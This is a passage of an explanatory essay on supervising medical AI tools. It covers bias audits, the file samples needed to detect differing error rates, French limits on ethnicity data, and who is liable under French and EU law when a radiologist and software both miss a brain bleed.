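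The experiment is most relevant to medical decisions that allocate something scarce, such as a place in a care program or an intensive care bed, because the decision-maker again compares people using a few recorded characteristics. It is less relevant to diagnosis, where the doctor can examine the patient and both want the right answer. The 55% figure probably doesn't apply to medicine at all, since it depends on the task and on how the software presents its grades. But the warning didn't work, which should worry any hospital that plans to keep using a biased tool and simply tell its staff about the bias.

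### Clinicians have biases too

Defenders of algorithms can reply that unaided clinicians also discriminate. Groh and colleagues found an example in decisions about biopsies (tissue samples taken for testing). For a skin lymphoma that can be life-threatening, both dermatologists and primary care doctors would have ordered needed biopsies less often on dark skin. For two common diseases that don't threaten life, dermatologists would have ordered unneeded biopsies more often on dark skin.

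People's biases differ, though, while software gives everyone the same advice. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, a simulation study published in December 2025, examines this difference. It cites immigration judges in Miami, where the most lenient judge was almost 17 times as likely as the strictest to let a Colombian asylum seeker stay. Consistent advice could reduce such differences between judges. But in the simulation, biased advice from an algorithm distorted decisions more than equally biased advice from people, because the algorithm's bias never varied.

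A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. If 20 nurses have different prejudices, some of these will cancel out across the department, but the bias of a tool that all 20 follow will not. For a hospital, the relevant comparison is between its clinicians alone, the software alone and the two together, since a tool with some bias may still be fairer than the service it replaces.

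Methods from psychology may also make reviewers less biased. Axt and To (2024) review such methods in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* In one hiring experiment, committing to the selection criteria in advance eliminated gender bias. In other experiments, people favored their own group less when they felt accountable for their decisions, and discriminated less by physical attractiveness after practice with feedback. Paying people to be accurate had no effect on discrimination by attractiveness.

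None of these experiments concerned patients, but a hospital could try the methods cheaply. Before opening any files, the doctors who choose patients for a care program could agree that the number of active illnesses and recent emergency visits will count most. They would have to choose the criteria carefully, because if they committed to using past spending, they would consistently repeat the software's mistake.

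### Reviewing a case, auditing groups and sampling files

Clinicians who review single cases, analysts who compare results by group and panels that read a sample of files can each find different faults.

| Form of supervision | Unfairness it can find | Unfairness it tends to miss | Can it help the current patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of one case | A result that is plainly wrong for this patient | Differences that only show across patients, and the reviewer's own bias | Yes |
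| Audit of results by group | Differences in error rates, or in illness at the same score | Harm to groups that the records don't identify | Rarely |
| Panel that samples cases | Reasons for errors, such as a missing symptom or a misleading input | All but the largest differences between groups | Rarely |

Paulus and Kent describe two competing aims of anti-discrimination law: anticlassification, which seeks to stop biased choices about individuals, and antisubordination, which seeks to reduce inequality between groups. Case review fits the first aim better, because a nurse can refuse to let ethnicity count against a patient. Only a comparison of groups can show whether a hospital is achieving the second aim.

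A difference found in an audit doesn't prove discrimination because, as Paulus and Kent point out, records alone can't establish the cause without further assumptions. If an audit shows that the triage tool underrates more patients in one group, a panel of clinicians and patient representatives can read those patients' files and look for the reason. Perhaps the patients needed an interpreter and nobody recorded their main complaint properly. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, similarly propose a rotating panel, drawn from several disciplines and from the people affected, to investigate the effects of algorithmic decisions.

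Clinicians could also receive the audit's results. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the hiring and lending study, recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This is sensible for a whole department, but an individual nurse would often have too few overrides in a small group of patients to support any conclusion.

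### How many cases a panel would need

Suppose the software makes errors for 10% of patients in group A and 15% in group B. The panel draws equal numbers of cases at random from each group, judges every case correctly, and treats cases as independent. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

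*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85] ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680.

The panel would have to read about 1,360 files. If it read 200 a year, half from each group, this would take almost seven years, and the manufacturer would probably have replaced the software by then. In any single year the panel would have only about a 19% chance of detecting the difference.

Less favorable assumptions raise the number quickly:

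- If group B makes up a tenth of patients and the panel samples the whole population at random, it needs about 4,300 files to include enough patients from B.
- If the panel recognizes only 80% of errors and wrongly counts 5% of correct decisions as errors, the gap it observes shrinks from 5 points to 3.75. It then needs about 1,370 files per group, twice as many.
- If the 10% and 15% are shares of emergencies that the software missed, and only one patient in 20 is an emergency, the panel needs about 13,600 random files per group. It can avoid this by selecting patients who turned out to be emergencies.

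Larger differences are much easier to find. With error rates of 10% and 30%, about 60 files per group would be enough.

An audit of electronic records can include every patient. In a department that sees 20,000 people a year, 2,000 of them in group B, analysts would almost certainly detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%. They would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and a little over 12%. This assumes that software can identify errors from the records, such as a patient who was assigned a low urgency level but needed intensive care the same day. If only a clinician can identify the errors, the audit is as slow as the panel.

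### When hospitals can't record ethnicity

All these calculations require the hospital to know who belongs to which group. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin as sensitive data, and France is stricter than most countries. In 2007 its Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. French researchers often use a person's birthplace or their parents' birthplace instead. A patient whose grandparents came from Senegal but whose parents were born in Lille would count as having no migration background, even if staff treated her differently because of her skin color.

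The AI Act allows bias audits to use sensitive data, but this doesn't help where hospitals never collected it, and it is unclear how the permission fits with the French ruling. Caution is justified because records of ethnicity can leak or be used for other purposes. But without such records, neither a hospital nor its patients can show whether its software treats ethnic groups equally.

Neighborhood is a common substitute, but it makes the difference between groups look smaller. Suppose group B makes up half of the patients in some districts and 5% in the others. If the true error rates are still 15% for group B and 10% for everyone else, auditors would see error rates of 12.5% in the first districts and 10.25% in the others. They would need about 3,100 cases from each kind of district, more than four times as many as with accurate data. If they found a difference, they would also have to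 work out whether ethnicity, income or distance from the hospital explained it.

Other methods avoid some of these problems. For skin disease, auditors can classify the photographs by skin type, as Groh and colleagues did when they compared estimated skin types. A hospital can ask patients to volunteer their ethnicity for a single audit, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse. An outside body could hold the ethnic data separately, link it to the results and return only totals to the hospital.

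Auditors can also test software without patient data by changing the ethnicity in test cases and comparing the software's outputs. Kusner and Loftus warn that this method can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of a person's situation are as easy to change as a name. This test would have missed the fault in the US care program, because that software didn't use race.

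## Who answers when a supervised decision harms a patient?

Reviews and audits won't catch every error, so some supervised decisions will harm patients. Suppose the woman with the headache has her CT scan in a French hospital and the software marks it as normal. The radiologist agrees, and the emergency doctor sends her home. Two days later her aneurysm bleeds again and leaves her with permanent brain damage. An expert who rereads the first scan finds a faint trace of blood.

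The patient could seek compensation from the radiologist, the hospital or the software's manufacturer, and she would have to prove something different against each. Renner and colleagues warn that a patient who never learns that the hospital used software can't exercise her rights against the manufacturer.

### The claim against the radiologist

France has no special liability rules for professionals who use AI. Under Article L1142-1 of the public health code, professionals and hospitals are generally liable for harm from prevention, diagnosis or care only if they were at fault. The patient must prove the fault, the damage, and a direct and certain link between them.

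A wrong diagnosis isn't automatically a fault. With the help of a medical expert, the court asks whether a competent and careful radiologist would have seen the trace. The patient's claim fails if most would have missed it. If it was plain to see, the radiologist can't use the software's answer as an excuse, because professionals are responsible for how they use AI and how much autonomy they allow it, as Renner and colleagues explain. A log showing that the radiologist signed the report four seconds after opening the scan would considerably strengthen her claim.

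Fault is harder to prove when the radiologist looked properly but the software's answer influenced what they saw. In Simon Associés' *Quelques petits devoirs de vacances*, a law firm's newsletter on a health law conference, the doctoral researcher Timothy James argues that fault becomes harder to prove as software grows more reliable and does more of the work. He suggests that patients focus on what people still control: the decision to use AI, its settings, its maintenance, and how staff take its results into account. Most of these are the hospital's responsibility.

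The lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the law doesn't require doctors to verify that an AI system is reliable, though she advises them to get training and check their insurance. A radiologist would probably not be at fault for missing a hidden weakness in the software, but could be for ignoring a warning about it.

Even if the woman proves fault, she may not receive full compensation. She might have suffered brain damage even with a correct diagnosis, and French courts often handle this uncertainty by compensating the lost chance of a better outcome. If full compensation would be 600,000 euros and prompt treatment would have given her a 40% chance of avoiding the damage, she receives 240,000 euros.

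### The claim against the hospital

If the radiologist works for a public hospital, the woman normally claims against the hospital, unless the fault was so personal that it falls outside the job. A self-employed radiologist is personally liable and relies on insurance.

The hospital may also be at fault for how it organized the work. It may have raised the alert threshold to reduce interruptions, never trained the radiologist, or failed to install an update. Renner and colleagues note that a missed update could breach the hospital's contract with the supplier and free the supplier from liability. Once the AI Act's oversight duties apply, a breach of them could help to show fault.

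French public hospitals are also liable without fault when medical equipment they use fails. The CJEU accepted this rule in 2011, in the case of a boy burned by a heated mattress during surgery. If French courts extend the rule to diagnostic software, the woman won't have to prove that anyone was careless. She will still have to show that the software failed, which is difficult because every such product misses some bleeds.

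### The claim against the manufacturer

In a product liability claim, the patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but she does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's 1985 directive covered software, but *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly does. Member states implement it through national legislation, and it applies to products first placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Software already on the market by then generally stays under the 1985 directive, so for years hospitals will use software covered by the old rules alongside software covered by the new ones.

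A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed bleed may not be enough to prove a defect. If the manufacturer states that its software detects 95% of bleeds, it should miss about 10 in every 200. The woman has much better evidence if the hospital's records show 30 misses in 200 confirmed bleeds. Those records may exist only because of an audit or a panel review.

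The new directive makes it easier to prove a claim in several ways:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
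- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind the defect typically causes.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But it can't reduce the patient's compensation by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error, because a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to her. National law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards.

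The manufacturer could still point to human review to dispute that the product was defective. It could argue that it sold the software for use with a radiologist, so nobody was entitled to expect the software to find every bleed alone. The woman could reply that courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and that manufacturers know about automation bias. If courts accept the manufacturer's argument too readily, a promise of human review will make an unsafe product harder to challenge.

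A hospital can become a manufacturer by developing software for its own use or by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Choosing a threshold that the supplier's instructions allow shouldn't count as a substantial modification, but retraining the model on local patients' data might.

The directive covers death, injury, and some losses of property and data, but not discrimination as such. A patient whom the US care-program software passed over could therefore claim under rules like these only if she showed that being left out of the program had damaged her health.

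### The directive that the EU abandoned

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to help people whose claims depended on fault. According to Simon Associés, it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had influenced the software's output. Businesses strongly opposed both measures. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

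A recital of the proposal excluded cases in which software only advised a person who then made the decision, on the ground that the harm could be traced to that person. The proposal would therefore mainly have helped patients harmed by automated decisions. Because a radiologist was involved in the woman's case, she would still have had to prove fault in the ordinary way, even under the proposal.

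### If the radiologist rejects a correct alert

Now suppose the software flags the bleed, but the radiologist sees no bleed, dismisses the alert and reports the scan as normal. The woman suffers the same brain damage.

| Claim | Radiologist agreed with software that missed the bleed | Radiologist rejected a correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's fault | A competent radiologist would have seen the bleed | A competent radiologist would have seen the bleed or investigated the alert |
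| Hospital's organization | Poor training, settings, workload or maintenance contributed | The same faults contributed, or frequent false alarms had taught staff to ignore alerts |
| Product defect | The software was less safe than people were entitled to expect | The alert was hard to notice or understand, or the software gave too many false alarms |

Her claim against the manufacturer is now much weaker, because the software found the bleed. Her claim against the radiologist looks stronger, because the file contains a warning that turned out to be right. But rejecting an alert isn't necessarily a fault. If 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software flags 18 of those and 10% of the other 980, it produces 116 alerts, of which 98 (84%) are false. Radiologists have to reject most of these alerts to do their job properly.

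A court should therefore ask how carefully the radiologist examined this scan and how often the software's alerts were wrong. A short note made at the time, such as "flagged area reviewed, appears to be an artifact," would support the radiologist's account. But the patient's lawyer could also use the note to see exactly where the radiologist went wrong, which may tempt some doctors to write less.

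### How mock jurors judge doctors

Researchers in the United States, where juries often decide malpractice cases, have tested how ordinary people judge doctors in these situations. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a case in which a treatment harmed a patient. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged whether the doctor's decision was reasonable.

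Doctors were better protected when they accepted the AI's advice to give standard care. They got no similar protection when they rejected its advice to give nonstandard care and gave standard care instead. So participants didn't simply favor doctors who stuck to ordinary practice, which some legal scholars had expected them to do.

A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*, is closer to the woman's case. More than 1,300 participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, and whether the AI had also missed the abnormality. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

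| Use of AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged the radiologist little, if at all, more leniently when an AI had made the same mistake than when no AI was used. But they judged the radiologist clearly more harshly for missing something the AI had found. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) reports that telling participants the AI's error rates made them more lenient. This makes sense, because rejecting an alert is weaker evidence of carelessness if many alerts are false.

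The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected how people judged the radiologist. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a missed brain bleed that caused irreversible damage. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version in which the radiologist had reviewed the scan either once or twice. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one review, compared with 53% after two. If the groups were about equal in size, the plausible range for this 22-point difference is roughly 11 to 33 points.

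The follow-up didn't examine why participants reacted this way. They may have seen the second review as a sign of diligence, although it changed nothing for the patient. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, told Radiology Business that hospitals could use such findings when deciding whether to buy a product, how doctors should work with it, or whether to settle a case.

These experiments measure reactions to short written cases. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the evidence together. In France, professional judges decide civil malpractice claims with the help of expert reports, so the percentages can't predict the outcome of the woman's claim.

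Liability could affect doctors' behavior. A radiologist who fears being sued has a reason to follow every alert, even when a careful look reveals nothing. In the example with 116 alerts, ordering another scan each time would mean 98 unnecessary scans. James raises a related concern about France, where fear of liability might push professionals to adopt the results of the best-performing systems. This could reduce errors if the software is more accurate than the doctor, but it would also remove the independent judgment that case-by-case review is meant to provide.

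A second review also takes time. Two extra minutes for each of 80 scans would add up to 160 minutes, a third of an eight-hour shift. A hospital might instead ask for a token second look to impress a jury. It should adopt double review only where this improves diagnosis, which it could check by using its own records to compare the errors that second reviews corrected with those they introduced.

### The moral crumple zone

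Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. They made serious errors, but Elish argues that blaming them obscures how automation had reduced their practice at flying by hand and then left them to cope with its failure. She relies on a few well-known accidents, so her argument shows how blame can shift to an operator but not how often this happens in hospitals.

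The comparison with a radiologist depends on working conditions. It is fair to hold a radiologist responsible for a careless reading if they had enough time, knew the patient's symptoms and were free to disagree, because they then had real control. A radiologist who has to clear a scan every few seconds is much closer to a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

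Renner and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that software will dilute responsibility until nobody feels answerable. Their draft guide recommends reminding everyone that humans keep final responsibility for the decision. This reminder is a good answer to a doctor who blames the software, but a hospital that repeats it without giving the doctor time and training creates the problem Elish describes.

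French rules already limit how much individual doctors pay, because public hospitals normally pay for their staff's mistakes. Criminal liability, however, is personal. At the conference that Simon Associés reported, the lawyer Mario-Pierre Stasi discussed a surgeon operating a robot from a console. The robot tears an artery and the patient dies, because its camera didn't show the surgeon the angle properly. Stasi thought judges might hold professionals responsible for the decisions of an autonomous system used in an operation they attended, and might even convict them of involuntary manslaughter. But judges would consider the professional's role, powers and means. If they give these factors serious weight, a surgeon who couldn't see the danger should have a good defense.

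### Would a named guarantor make this clearer?

To "answer for" a system can mean explaining and correcting what went wrong, or paying damages and accepting punishment. A guarantor is well placed to explain and correct errors, but also holding that person liable for damages or punishment would usually be unfair, because no guarantor controls the design, the staffing and the individual diagnosis together.

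For the treating clinician, who is already liable for a careless reading, the title adds little except blame for other people's choices.

A named overseer could make responsibility much clearer. If the hospital's written rules require the overseer to check the rate of missed bleeds every month and stop the software when it passes a set limit, the woman's lawyer can find out what the overseer knew and when. The hospital would also have trouble claiming that nobody was in charge. But an overseer with two hours a week and no power to stop the software would be easy to blame for harm they couldn't prevent.

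Under French criminal law, managers can sometimes escape liability by delegating their powers to an employee, but only if that employee has the competence, authority and means to use them. A hospital director might therefore try to avoid liability by presenting the overseer's appointment as a delegation. The same conditions would protect an overseer whom the hospital had appointed only on paper.

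An internal panel usually has no separate legal existence, so the hospital would normally pay any compensation. The panel's records could still help patients. If the panel warned the hospital in March that the software was missing faint bleeds, and the hospital was still using it unchanged in June, the woman would have strong evidence of fault. But members who expect lawyers to read their minutes may write less candidly, and patient representatives in particular are unlikely to volunteer if they could be personally liable.

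An outside body can answer for its own approvals and inspections, which is useful when a product fails in many hospitals. But the woman would have to prove that the body supervised badly, and that supervision is only remotely connected to what happened to her in the emergency department. An outside guarantor may also lead the hospital to assume that someone else has checked the software.

### Making the hospital or the manufacturer pay

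One alternative is to make the hospital liable for every harmful failure of the software it uses, whoever was at fault. The patient would only have to sue the hospital, and the hospital would have a reason to buy safer products and give reviewers enough time. French public hospitals already face a similar rule when equipment fails. Extending the rule to small private practices would be harder, because they have less money and less power to negotiate with suppliers.

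The manufacturer is the better target for claims about faults in the model, since it can correct the faults and include the cost of claims in its price. But it can't control a hospital that uses the software on the wrong patients or removes the radiologists it had planned for. The simplest arrangement for patients may be to claim from the hospital and let the hospital recover money from the manufacturer. Purchase contracts would then have to give the hospital access to the software's logs and leave the manufacturer liable to the hospital.

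### Compensation without fault

Neither approach helps a harmed patient when everyone acted properly and the software performed as promised. Such cases will occur regularly if countries allow screening programs in which no doctor reviews the cases that software clears. In the February draft, Renner and colleagues therefore raised the possibility of treating harmful errors in these programs as no-fault medical accidents. ONIAM, the French public body that compensates victims of medical accidents, would then pay.

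ONIAM's existing rules probably wouldn't cover most of these patients. They require that the harm be serious, result directly from prevention, diagnosis or care, and be abnormal given the patient's health and its likely course. If software wrongly clears a woman with breast cancer, the harm comes from the cancer, which grows as untreated cancers do. Parliament would probably have to write a specific rule for missed diagnoses.

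The cost could be manageable. Suppose a program clears 100,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. If half of those 100 suffer harm averaging 50,000 euros, the program owes 2.5 million euros, or 25 euros for each person it clears. A charge on each examination could pay for this, with manufacturers contributing more if their products missed more cases. These figures are invented, but a country could estimate the real ones from a trial that follows patients for several years.

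The new product liability directive also lets member states use or create compensation schemes, preferably not funded by public revenue, for people injured by a defective product when nobody can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent. This provision wouldn't cover injuries from software that met its stated accuracy and wasn't defective, so a screening fund would need its own basis in national law.

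Compensation without fault can also help supervision, because doctors and panels may report errors more openly if a patient's payment doesn't depend on proving that one of them was careless. Sweden's patient insurance works partly this way, paying for certain avoidable injuries without requiring proof of negligence.

A hospital or manufacturer may have less reason to improve if a fund pays for its mistakes. The fund should therefore be able to recover money from anyone who was at fault, and should publish the number of claims for each product. To claim, patients would also need to know that the software had wrongly cleared them. In a program without human review, nobody will tell them unless someone follows up the cases it cleared.
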